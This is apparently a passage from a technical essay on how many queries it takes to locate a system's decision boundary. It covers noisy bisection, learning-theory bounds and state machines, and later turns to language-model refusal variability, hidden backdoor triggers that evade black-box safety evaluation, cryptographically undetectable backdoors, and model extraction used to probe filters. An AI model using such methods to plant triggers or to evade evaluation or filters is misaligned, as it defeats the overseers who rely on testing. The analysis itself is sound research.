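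A better method keeps a probability for every position and never rules any out. Castro and Nowak call it probabilistic bisection and credit the idea to Horstein. Suppose the observer uses it on the gate with p = 0.1. All 1,024 positions start with equal probability, and the observer submits the median, 0.5. Suppose the gate accepts, which is nine times as likely if the threshold is above 0.5 as if it is not. The observer multiplies the probability of each position above 0.5 by 1.8 and that of every other position by 0.2, so the upper half now has 90% of the total.

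The new median is 0.722, slightly below 0.75 because the lower half still holds some of the probability. Suppose the gate rejects 0.722. The observer multiplies the probability of positions above 0.722 by 0.2 and the rest by 1.8. This leaves 18% of the probability below 0.5, 72% between 0.5 and 0.722, and 10% above 0.722. The next query is at 0.599. If the first answer was false, later answers will gradually restore probability to the lower half.

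A query at the median yields the most information the noise allows, C bits, because the observer considers both answers equally likely there. Each answer multiplies the probability of the true position by 1.8 nine times in ten and by 0.2 one time in ten. In bits, that is a gain of 0.85 or a loss of 2.32, for an average gain of 0.531, which is C at this noise level. The true position starts 10 bits short of certainty, so the search takes about 19 answers, plus some extra to allow for bad luck and to reach the required confidence. The search also slows down at the end, because no query can split the probability evenly once a single position has more than half of it.

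Burnashev and Zigangirov posed this problem in 1974. According to Gretta and Price's *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, their method takes an average of

(log₂ M + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / C

answers, where δ is the permitted probability of error. Castro and Nowak quote a guarantee, also from Burnashev and Zigangirov, for a search of fixed length n. On the gate, it limits the probability of error to M(½ + √(p(1 − p)))^n. The table applies both results to 1,024 positions with a 10% error.

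| Noise p | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Burnashev and Zigangirov, average length | Burnashev and Zigangirov, fixed length | Bisection with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 294 | 479 | 910 | about 1,300 |

The average is within a factor of two of the minimum, and the gap narrows as the number of positions grows, because confidence requires only a fixed number of extra answers. In the limit, only a factor of 1 − δ separates the two. Gretta and Price show how to remove that factor as well. An observer who may be wrong 10% of the time can give up before asking anything in nearly 10% of cases, which lowers the average. This doesn't shorten the remaining searches, and they prove that these must still use close to (log₂ M)/C answers when M is large, provided that the noise isn't too close to one half.

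### Boundaries where the answer changes gradually

Answers get noisier near a gradual boundary, unlike near the gate's threshold. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Doses close to that dose also kill close to half, so they are hard to tell from it.

Karp and Kleinberg (2007) modelled this as a search through n coins, ordered by increasing probability of heads, for a place where the probability crosses a target. The observer only has to find a coin whose probability is within h of the target, because neighbouring coins may be almost identical. They proved that this takes on the order of log n/h² tosses, and that no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. But their constants are enormous. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms beats simple repetition only if the number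 of coins has trillions of digits.

Gretta and Price's own method starts with the median search described above. If many coins are close to the target, the search moves among them without settling on one, but any of them is an acceptable answer. Gretta and Price prove that a fixed share of the places the search visits are good answers. Their method then picks a short list spread across those places and runs a slower search on the list. In simulations with a billion coins and h = 0.1, bisection with repetition took 2.3 times as many tosses as this method.

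These results measure closeness by probability. For location error, we need to know how fast the answer probability changes with distance. For example, a softer gate might accept low scores with probability 0.9 and high scores with probability 0.1, with the probability falling linearly across a strip 0.2 wide centred on the threshold. The slope in the strip has magnitude 4, so moving the threshold by Δ changes the acceptance probability by at most 4Δ at any score.

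Two coins whose probabilities of heads are a and a + h, with h small, have a KL divergence of about h²/(2a(1 − a)) nats. With h = 4Δ, this is about 32Δ² nats per answer at the 50% point and 89Δ² at the ends of the slope. The divergence is of order Δ² whichever scores the observer submits, so telling the two thresholds apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² answers. With a 10% error, the two-point bound is at least 128 answers for Δ = 0.01 and about 11,600 for Δ = 0.001. For the sharp gate at p = 0.1, one answer is enough at either value of Δ, because the observer can submit a score between the two thresholds however close they are.

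Someone who knows the slope's exact shape can distinguish thresholds 0.01 apart with about 430 answers from one end of the slope, compared with about 1,030 from the 50% point, because answers are less random when their probability is near 0.1 or 0.9. If the shape is unknown, answers from the ends don't reveal where the middle is.

Castro and Nowak analyse observers who know the shape only roughly. They assume that at a distance r from the boundary, |η − 1/2| lies between two constant multiples of r^(κ−1). The exponent κ describes how gradual the boundary is. The probability jumps at the boundary if κ = 1, crosses one half at a steady slope if κ = 2, and flattens out at the crossing if κ is above 2. They measure success by excess risk, which is the extra probability of predicting an answer wrongly when the observer uses the estimated boundary instead of the true one. For κ above 1, they prove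 that the worst-case excess risk can fall no faster than n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) for active observers and n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) for passive ones. With κ = 2, these limits are 1/n and n^(−2/3).

Excess risk grows like the κ-th power of location error, so we can convert these rates into the number of answers needed for a location error of ε. The table omits constants, and it omits logarithmic factors except in the active jump case.

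| Shape of the crossing | Active observer | Passive observer |
|---|---|---|
| Jump (κ = 1) | log(1/ε) | 1/ε |
| Steady slope (κ = 2) | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Flat at the crossing (κ = 3) | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ |

Both columns follow from a simple count. Within ε of the boundary, the answer probability differs from one half by about ε^(κ−1), and detecting a bias that small takes about 1/ε^(2κ−2) answers. An active observer can make all of its queries in that region. Only a fraction of about ε of a passive observer's random queries falls there, so a passive observer needs about 1/ε times as many answers. Choosing queries saves only this factor. The saving reduces the number of answers from 100 to 7 at a jump and from a million to 10,000 on a steady slope, and it makes less difference to the total as κ increases.

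The figures in the passive column depend on the observer not knowing the gate's shape. If the observer knew the soft gate's slope exactly, random scores anywhere on the slope would help locate the gate, and about 1/ε² of them would be enough.

Castro and Nowak's method for gradual boundaries comes within a logarithmic factor of the active limit. It runs the Burnashev–Zigangirov search on a grid of scores, with finer grids for longer traces. A grid point might fall almost exactly on the boundary, where both answers are equally likely, so they split the answers among three grids, each shifted by a third of a step. At most one grid can have a point too close to the boundary, so the method accepts any two results that agree. Castro and Nowak consider this split wasteful and report that the plain search seems to work very well in practice.

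### Boundaries in many dimensions

Most systems take inputs with many features, so the boundary is a surface. The simplest surface is flat, as when a lender adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. An active observer can find one accepted and one rejected applicant and bisect the line between them until it has a point close to the boundary. Each such point takes about log(1/ε) answers, and with d features, d well-spread points determine the surface.

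The total of d log(1/ε) answers is close to the minimum. Flat boundaries through a fixed point differ only in direction, and an observer has to distinguish roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) directions. Identifying one takes about (d − 1) log₂(1/ε) bits, and each answer provides at most one bit. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite active methods that reach this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for some well-behaved distributions of inputs. For passive observers they give d/ε. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, the formulas give about 660 answers for active methods and 10,000 for passive observers, ignoring constant factors.

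Locating a curved boundary takes many more answers. Castro and Nowak describe the boundary as a height that varies smoothly with the other d − 1 coordinates, where α measures the smoothness. For example, α = 2 means that the curvature is limited. Their method runs a separate one-dimensional search along each line of a regular grid and fits polynomials between the results. If the lines are a distance s apart, the fit is off by about s^α, so an error of ε requires (1/ε)^ρ lines, where ρ = (d − 1)/α. Each search takes (1/ε)^(2κ−2) answers, for a total of (1/ε)^(2κ−2+ρ). A passive observer again needs 1/ε times as many. These figures agree with the limits on excess risk that Castro and Nowak prove, which are n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−2)) for active queries and n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−1)) for passive observation.

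The logarithmic rate therefore disappears even when there is no noise. With ten features and α = 2, ρ is 4.5, and placing a sharp boundary to within 0.01 takes on the order of a billion answers for an active observer and 100 billion for a passive one. A flat boundary with ten features takes about 70, so an observer who knows, or correctly guesses, that a system uses a simple weighted sum needs far fewer answers.

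The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is a standard measure of how varied a candidate set is, and it works even when the set is infinite. It is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because the gate can give a single input either answer but can't reject the lower of two inputs and accept the higher. Flat boundaries with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1, or d if they all pass through a fixed point. For sharp boundaries without noise, the number of answers a passive observer needs is at most about the VC dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is now the permitted disagreement. No comparable formula covers active observers, because choosing queries can help far more with one candidate set than with another of the same VC dimension.

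### A hidden interval

Suppose a filter rejects every score except those in one interval of width 0.001, and the observer knows only that it is one of the 1,000 such intervals that fill the range from 0 to 1. Like the thresholds, this candidate set has a VC dimension of 1. Yet bisection does not help, because a rejection at 0.5 rules out only one of the 1,000 intervals. Every answer is the same until a query hits the right interval, so earlier answers do not help the observer choose better queries than a list written in advance. With either method, the observer has to try 899 intervals, and guess if they all fail, to name the right one with 90% probability. Choosing scores at random takes about 2,300 queries.

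If we let each answer carry up to one bit, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only eight answers, far below the number needed. The first answer carries just 0.011 bits, because the observer is already nearly certain that it will be a rejection.

The number of queries needed also depends on how precise the observer has to be. A copy that rejects everything disagrees with the filter on only 0.1% of evenly spread scores, so an observer who can accept that error rate needs no queries.

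The two candidate sets differ in their disagreement coefficient. A candidate is nearby if it disagrees with the true boundary on at most a share r of inputs. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least one nearby candidate disagrees with the true boundary. The coefficient is the largest value of the region's share of inputs divided by r, for r above the precision the observer wants. For thresholds under evenly spread scores, the nearby candidates lie within r on either side of the true threshold, so the region's share is 2r and the coefficient is 2. Any two of the hidden intervals disagree on 0.2% of scores, so at r = 0.002 every candidate is nearby. The region then covers the whole range, and the coefficient is 1/0.002, or 500.

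An observer can work in rounds, querying only inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree. If each candidate is wrong on at most a share r of all inputs, the inputs worth querying make up at most the disagreement coefficient times r. A candidate that is wrong on a share r/2 of all inputs is then wrong on at least 1/(2 × coefficient) of the ones worth querying. Eliminating such candidates takes a number of random queries proportional to the coefficient times the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Each round halves r, so log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough to reach error ε. The total number of queries therefore grows logarithmically with 1/ε when the coefficient is 2, but this advantage is lost when the coefficient is near 1/ε.

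*Lower Bounds for Passive and Active Learning* uses information-theoretic methods to prove lower bounds for passive and active observers. The bounds depend on Alexander's capacity function, whose largest value Hanneke rediscovered in work on active learning as the disagreement coefficient.

Hidden regions make less difference when boundaries are gradual. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) studies Tsybakov's noise conditions, which limit the share of inputs whose answer probability is close to one half. Its general upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors if the exponent in the condition is at most 1/2, which for a boundary on a line corresponds to κ of 2 or more. The rates for the line suggest a reason, since with κ = 2, reducing the excess risk to ε takes about 1/ε answers even for a single threshold. Searching the whole range for an interval that covers a share ε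 of it takes no more answers than that.

Adaptive queries have the same weakness in a related problem, which is to estimate a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, from noisy weighted sums of them. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) proves that in the worst case, first finding the nonzero entries and then measuring only those gains at most a logarithmic factor over using random weights chosen in advance, because finding the nonzero entries uses up all the measurements. If the nonzero entries are large, they can be found early and the gain can be substantial.

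### How often language models change their reply

Measurements of refusals give some idea of how gradual a chatbot's boundary is. If the boundary were a jump with no noise, the chatbot would either always or never refuse a given request. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most requests come close to this, but that chatbots refuse a sizeable minority on some attempts and not on others.

The share of requests that change label depends heavily on what counts as a change. Larsen's figures of 18% to 28%, which average 24.9% over the four models, include changes between refusing and answering in part. The average drops to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of requests changed label from one random seed to another, roughly twice as many as at temperature 0. The judge was also inconsistent.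 In 154 cases, one model gave five identical replies to a request at temperature 0, and in nine of those cases the judge gave the replies different labels.

Larsen also found that 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. So a single model can have a nearly sharp boundary on one topic and a very gradual one on another.

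Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts at a temperature of 2.0, well above usual settings. For prompts that a model refuses when it always picks the most likely next word, an average of 91.9% of the sampled replies were still refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of a non-refusal on each try, we would expect about 57% to get at least one. The comparison is rough because some of the 8.1% was garbled text, but it suggests that the non-refusals are concentrated in a minority of prompts near the boundary and that the models refuse the rest almost every time.

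Repeating a query only a few times misses much of the variation in a model's answers. A model that refuses a request 97% of the time has a 91% chance of refusing it three times in a row, but only a 5% chance of refusing it 100 times in a row. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) put 90 prompts to four models at temperature 0, first three times each and then 100 times. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test. But the paper counts incoherent text as failure, and such text made up most of the failures of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, so these figures overstate how often models switch between refusing and answering.

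In models that reason before they reply, most of the randomness seems to enter during the reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave 1,946 prompts to four open models, generating five chains of reasoning for each prompt and five final replies for each chain. Replies varied much less within a chain than between chains, and for GPT-OSS-20B they barely varied once the reasoning was fixed. In one of the other models, whether the model complied could depend on the first sentence of the reasoning. It nearly always complied when the reasoning opened with the question of how someone might commit identity theft, and always refused when it opened with the observation that someone was asking how to. An observer who repeats a request gets a new chain of reasoning each time, so each reply is separate evidence, whereas five replies from the same chain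 would provide little more evidence than one.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tested too few wordings of each request to support its conclusion that behaviour is rarely ambiguous and changes sharply. Across different wordings of the same request, two Claude models were consistent 87% to 89% of the time and GPT-5.2 was consistent 75% of the time, yet for each model at most one request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But each request had only about three versions, and three replies can only give a rate of 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, so rates near 50% would be missing however gradual the boundary was.

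None of these studies is precise enough to estimate κ. Larsen's 20 replies per request measure a refusal rate near 50% only to within about 20 percentage points, and distinguishing 50% from 55% with a 10% chance of error would take about 650 replies. The requests also don't lie along a line, so we can't infer how far a request is from the boundary from a refusal rate of, say, 70%. Measuring the slope would require changing a single request in small steps and repeating each version hundreds of times.

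## When no bounded trace can settle where the boundary lies

An observer can find every boundary described so far by submitting enough well-chosen inputs, because each answer adds some evidence. In other cases, no number of answers is enough. Suppose the gate's threshold is either 0.7 or 0.8, and the observer can only submit scores below 0.5. The gate treats those scores the same way under both thresholds, so even a million answers give the observer no evidence about which threshold it uses.

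Two systems with different boundaries are non-identifiable up to length L if they give the same distribution over all traces of up to L answers, whatever rule the observer uses to choose inputs. The KL divergence between their traces is then zero, so by the two-point bound, every method of deciding between them is wrong at least half the time under one of the two. When a boundary is only hard to find, the answers to well-chosen inputs add at least a little divergence, and a long enough trace accumulates as much as the observer needs.

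If a deterministic system has K possible inputs and no memory, an observer who can submit all of them can always locate the whole boundary from the K answers. An astronomically large K increases the number of queries needed but doesn't make the boundary impossible to locate. Locating the boundary is harder if the system remembers earlier inputs, if the boundary moves, or if the observer can't submit the inputs that would reveal it.

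### Machines with memory

A card issuer that declines the fourth purchase within an hour may accept or decline the same purchase depending on what came before it, so its decision boundary separates sequences of purchases. The standard model of such a system is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state.

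Engineers who test finite state machines want a finite set of tests that only machines equivalent to the specification can pass. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* why no such set exists. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine that follows the specification for the first N inputs and then departs from it will pass every test.

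Testers therefore choose a fault domain beforehand, which is a set of candidate machines that usually contains all machines with at most m states. Vaandrager and Melse trace this idea to Moore, who described thought experiments on sequential machines in 1956, and to Hennie in 1964. Vasilevskii and Chow later independently discovered what is now called the W-method, which generates tests that expose every faulty machine in such a set.

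Moore used combination locks to show how quickly the number of tests can grow. A keypad lock with a six-digit code, for example, might show "locked" after each digit unless the last six digits match the code, in which case it opens. There are a million possible codes. The first five digits always produce "locked", so a trace of five digits or fewer carries no information about the code. From the sixth digit on, each digit tests at most one code. Even if the observer orders the digits so that each of these completes an untried code, the observer needs 900,004 digits to name the right code with 90% probability.

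Yet the lock needs only six states, because it only has to track how many digits of the code, from 0 to 5, the latest entries match. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the W-method uses on the order of s² × i^(e+1) tests, where s is the number of states in the specification, i is the number of possible inputs, and e is the number of extra states the tested machine may have. If the specification is a lock that never opens, then s = 1, i = 10 and e = 5, and the formula gives a million. The tests must include all million codes, because each code opens some six-state lock that otherwise behaves exactly like the specification.

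The lock can be identified if the code length is known, though this takes many attempts. If the code can have any length, no finite run of "locked" answers can show that the lock never opens.

Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume only a few extra states, since one more yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They instead propose a candidate set containing every machine whose states all lie within k steps of the states that a chosen list of input sequences reaches. In the lock example, with k = 5 and the starting state as the only reference point, this set includes machines with up to 111,111 states. The same million six-digit tests cover them all, provided each test begins from the starting state, because together they try every digit in every state. Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method and several related methods are complete for these larger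 sets, while three other prominent methods sometimes miss faults. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves the W-method complete for a similar candidate set in a more general class of machines. But increasing k by one still multiplies the number of tests by ten, and a lock with a seven-digit code lies outside the set for k = 5.

Testing also changes some machines permanently. If a lock seals itself after three wrong six-digit entries, an observer gets three tries and a final guess. The observer's chance of naming the right code is then at most four in a million, even though the set of possible codes is finite and known.

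### Regions that tests rarely reach

A rare region doesn't strictly make a boundary non-identifiable, because a test could land in it, but the observer may need many tests before one does. If a system misbehaves only in a region with probability ε under the test distribution, m independent random tests all miss the region with probability (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 tests, that probability is 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 30,000 tests.

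Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this into bounds on how accurately harm can be estimated. The model gives the same answers as a safe model outside a hidden trigger set. Inputs fall in this set with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in use. For example, a self-driving car's tests might include little snow, while its owner drives only in snow. L is the difference in average harm between inputs inside and outside the trigger set. An observer who knew the trigger set and the distribution of inputs in use could compute how often the model would encounter trigger inputs, so a limit on estimating harm is also a limit on locating this boundary.

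For a passive observer who sees m random tests, Srivastava proves that the average error in the estimated harm is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m in the worst case. The proof applies the two-point bound to a safe model and an unsafe one, and loses a factor of two. With no tests, the best strategy is to report the midpoint of the two possible harm levels, which is off by δL/2 in both cases, whereas the formula gives δL/4.

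For active observers, the proof uses a hash function, which assigns a random-looking number between 0 and 1 to each input. The inputs with numbers below ε form the trigger set. As with the hidden interval, misses don't help the observer choose better queries, so each new query has probability ε of hitting this set. The chance of a hit within m queries is at most mε, and the worst-case average error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

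The table gives both bounds in percentage points for ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1.

| Number of tests | Chance that random tests all miss | Least error, passive | Least error, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 4.5 | 0.00225 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.25 | no bound |

The bound for active observers is too small to restrict them much. An observer who reports the safe model's harm level without making any queries is off by only about 0.01 points on average, because in this construction the trigger set's average probability is just ε in deployment too. Srivastava nevertheless claims in the abstract that no outside evaluator can reliably estimate the risk while mε stays bounded, which is much more than the active theorem shows. An extension to triggers that only partly change the answers is also wrong as stated. Its formula for active observers includes a factor of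 1 − c, where c = 1 means fully visible triggers, so it gives zero in the case the original theorem covers.

A stronger bound is possible if the observer can't see which inputs the system will receive in use. In one example, the inputs are divided into 10,000 cells that are equally likely in testing. The trigger set is one cell chosen at random, and every input in use comes from that cell. An active observer who makes 1,000 queries, however well chosen, still has at least a 90% chance of missing that cell. The safe and unsafe models differ in harm by the full L, so the average error is at least (L/2)(1 − mε), or 0.45 for L = 1. Srivastava attributes large gaps between δ and ε for active observers to limits on computation, but the bound in this example holds even for an observer with unlimited computing power.

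The difficulty disappears if the observer can see inputs from actual use. An observer who can run the model on about 740 of these inputs, drawn at random, and score the answers can estimate the average harm to within 5 points with 95% confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. Srivastava instead recommends using a probe on the model's internals to detect when the trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the trigger is active, the formula gives about 62,000 samples for the same precision, and the probe also requires inputs from actual use. A probe is therefore worthwhile mainly when the answers are difficult to score.

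### Boundaries hidden by computation

A trace can determine a boundary even when there is no practical way to compute the boundary from it. Suppose a filter computes each yes-or-no answer from the input and a secret 128-bit key, using a function whose answers look random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 148 answers the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in a million. By Fano's inequality, identifying the key with a 10% chance of error takes at least 115 answers, so 148 is close to the information-theoretic minimum. But a computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and nobody knows a much faster method for well-designed functions.

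The bounds from KL divergence and Fano's inequality hold for observers with unlimited computing power, so they also hold for real observers. For this filter, however, a real observer can do far less than the bounds allow.

Srivastava also has a computational theorem, which uses a trapdoor function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret. Each input is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the trigger is active when f(y) = x. Random test pairs almost never satisfy this, but someone who knows the secret can find a matching y for any x, so every input in use can be a trigger. The observer doesn't know which f the model uses, and Srivastava argues that finding a trigger would therefore require inverting f or guessing blindly. That doesn't follow from the stated assumption. RSA, for example, is a trapdoor function that raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after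 division by a large number. It maps 1 to 1 whatever the key, so if f is RSA, the observer can activate the trigger by submitting (1, 1).

Digital signatures avoid this shortcut. A signature is a number that anyone can check with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can feasibly compute one for a new message. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses signatures to add a hidden boundary to any classifier. In its example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who can tell a customer how to change a few minor digits of an application so that the classifier approves it. An observer who can query both the original and the altered classifier, but lacks the key, can't feasibly find any input on which they differ. Seeing some of the changed applications doesn't help the observer produce another.

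Goldwasser and colleagues' second result concerns random Fourier features, a method in which part of the model consists of random numbers. The supplier can plant the hidden mechanism by tampering only with those numbers. Instead of just a trace, the observer receives the finished model and all of its training data, which determine the boundary completely. Even so, no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an unaltered one, if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is as hard as cryptographers believe. They give a similar construction for a simple neural network with one hidden layer.

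In principle, the supplier can produce a classifier whose decision boundary lies very close to every input, but which no efficient test can distinguish from one whose boundary is far from every ordinary input. An observer with a complete description of the system could therefore still be wrong about the boundary's position near every input. The proofs cover specific training methods, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible for other popular methods.

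### Boundaries that move

A boundary can also change while the observer is still collecting answers, as with the threshold that Stripe's software adjusts automatically. Suppose an operator moves the gate's threshold to a new random position among the 1,024 after every 16 answers. Answers from before the last move carry no information about the current position, so the observer never has more than 16 useful ones. At p = 0.1, the longer form of Fano's inequality requires at least 17 answers for a 10% error rate, so no observer can reach that rate, even with a trace of a million answers.

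An observer can follow a threshold that moves gradually, but only with limited precision. Suppose the answers are noiseless and the threshold moves by at most v in either direction between them. The observer knows an interval that must contain the threshold. A query at the midpoint halves this interval, and the movement then widens it by v at each end. The interval's width just after an answer approaches 2v and never drops below it, so the worst-case location error is always at least v. Other queries do no better, because the less favourable answer always leaves at least half of the interval.

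Drift causes more trouble at a gradual boundary, where the observer has to average many answers. Suppose the soft gate's threshold drifts by up to a millionth per answer. Ignoring constants, averaging n answers leaves a random error of about 1/√n, while the threshold may have moved by n/1,000,000. Both are 0.01 at 10,000 answers. Beyond that, the possible drift grows faster than the random error shrinks.

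### From one setting to another

Sometimes the observer has an unlimited trace from one setting and wants to know how the system will behave in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive what behaviour in the first setting reveals about behaviour in the second. They assume that the system, which they call an agent, picks the option with the best expected outcome according to some model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each option in the first setting. The boundary then separates situations where the agent prefers one option from those where it prefers another.

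Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the observed patients, treatment A works for 60% and treatment B for 40%. Blood pressure also matters, and 40% of the patients have a blood pressure in a certain range. Suppose all patients take a second drug that puts them in that range. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond once their blood pressure changed. Patients already in the range who responded to treatment A make up 40% of the total, so with the drug, treatment A works for between 40% and 100% of patients. The same calculation gives 20% to 80% for treatment B.

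Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the record perfectly. In the first, the success rates with the drug are 80% for treatment A and 20% for treatment B. In the second, they are 40% and 80%. The agent would choose A under the first model and B under the second, and more data of the same kind can't reveal which model it uses.

An observer can rule out an option only if its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some other option. This is more likely if the new condition was already common. If 95% of the observed patients had been in the blood-pressure range, each interval would be only 5 points wide, and a difference of 20 points within that group would have settled the choice. Observing the agent in several settings also narrows the intervals. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any option if they know only that something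 about a variable will change, but not how. Their results become weaker still when the agent's model is slightly inaccurate or when the agent pursues a goal that only resembles the recorded one.

An observer who can put the agent in the new setting and record its choices doesn't need these inferences, unless the agent behaves differently when someone is testing it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish a weaker system from an exact imitation of it. This follows almost directly from the definition of non-identifiability, since the two give the same distribution over traces. A less obvious result applies when the observer can't distinguish all inputs. Suppose an observer reads scores to two decimal places, sends them to a system and accepts any reply that looks the same as what it sent. A system that reads only one decimal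 place has to give the same reply to 0.52 and 0.54, so it fails at least one of those tests. A system that reads three decimal places can round its replies and pass every test. Passing therefore shows that the system draws at least the distinctions the observer draws, but not whether it draws finer ones.

### How small the candidate set really is

Hash-based triggers and locks with codes of unlimited length are constructions for proofs. Srivastava concedes that the bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models contain hidden triggers. So one could reasonably reply that real systems come from a far smaller candidate set.

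A smaller set of candidates can help a great deal. Suppose a deterministic system without memory is one of M candidates, and the observer names any candidate that fits a trace of random inputs. A candidate that disagrees with the system on more than a share ε of inputs fits m answers with probability below (1 − ε)^m. Summing this bound over all M candidates shows that (ln M + ln 10)/ε answers are enough to keep disagreement within ε with 90% probability. For a rule that someone could write in 1,000 bits, that is about 70,000 answers for 1% disagreement. For a network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, it is nearly nine trillion. Knowing that the candidate set is finite therefore helps little in practice if the set includes every setting of a large network's parameters. Even for the 1,000-bit rule, the guarantee permits errors in a rare region that contains less than a share ε of inputs.

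The observer can justify a small set of candidates with facts about how the system was built. A device with 20 bits of memory has at most about a million states, and a law that requires lenders to use a weighted sum of listed features would make the boundary flat. A hash-based trigger is implausible in a model trained on ordinary data by an ordinary method, but the observer has to trust whoever trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could prove it followed the agreed training procedure with random numbers it didn't choose, but they warn that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The assumption that small changes to an input rarely change the answer is harder to defend for neural networks, because researchers have found inputs that violate it in a wide range of trained classifiers.

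The trace alone gives little or no reason to exclude candidates. Suppose an observer assigns a 1% chance to a system misbehaving in a region that each random test has a 0.0001 probability of hitting. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that chance falls only to 0.37%. If the observer instead assigns a 1% chance to the system starting to misbehave after its 10,001st input, the same 10,000 tests leave that chance at 1%.

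## Extracting boundaries and whole models from real systems

Researchers have copied real classifiers from their answers, usually after using other information to narrow down which models were possible, such as knowing that the system was a weighted sum or a neural network of a certain shape. Some attacks took about a thousand answers and others more than 100 billion. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the attackers wanted the copy to do.

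### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues rank three goals for copying a model, from easiest to hardest: accuracy, fidelity, and functional equivalence. An accurate copy gives the correct answer about as often as the original does. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on most inputs, and a functionally equivalent copy agrees on every input. Accuracy and fidelity conflict when the original makes mistakes, because a high-fidelity copy repeats them.

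Fidelity matters most for the boundary because it measures agreement directly, whereas accuracy limits disagreement only loosely. Two spam filters that each sort 95% of mail correctly agree on everything if they make the same mistakes, but disagree on 10% of mail if they never make the same mistake. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that there are often many models that reach almost the same accuracy while relying on different features. An observer who builds one of these models may get a boundary quite different from the original's.

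The distribution of inputs used to measure a copy's agreement with the original also matters. Someone who wants to get a forbidden message past a filter can try out variations on a copy first, but this only works if the copy agrees with the filter on altered messages close to the boundary. Agreement on ordinary mail is weak evidence of that, because most ordinary mail may lie far from the boundary.

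Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with access to all their weights, so no known method is fast in every case. Attackers therefore report how closely the two networks' weights match, or how often the networks' answers agree on a sample of inputs.

### Linear classifiers and commercial services

Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack recovered linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, from labels alone. One way is to start from any input and use bisection to find how much a single feature must change to flip the answer, then repeat this from the same input for each of the other features. If feature i must change by tᵢ, its weight is proportional to 1/tᵢ. With 100 features and 20 answers per bisection, the whole classifier takes about 2,000 answers, which is close to the minimum for a flat boundary.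 The method assumes that the system accepts extreme inputs, since a feature with a tiny weight has to change a lot before the answer flips.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial prediction services, some of which returned a probability along with each label. Exact probabilities make a linear model much easier to copy. In logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, each exact probability gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 100 features and a constant term has 101 unknowns, so 101 well-chosen queries are enough to recover it, about a twentieth as many as are needed with labels alone. According to Jagielski and colleagues' survey of earlier attacks, Tramèr and colleagues also recovered functionally equivalent decision trees. For neural networks, they trained a copy on the answers, aiming for accuracy and fidelity.

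### Recovering a neural network from its labels

Work on exact recovery has concentrated on ReLU networks. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the neuron is active and outputs it. Otherwise it outputs zero. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network's output is also a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so its decision boundary is flat. The boundary usually bends where a neuron switches on or off.

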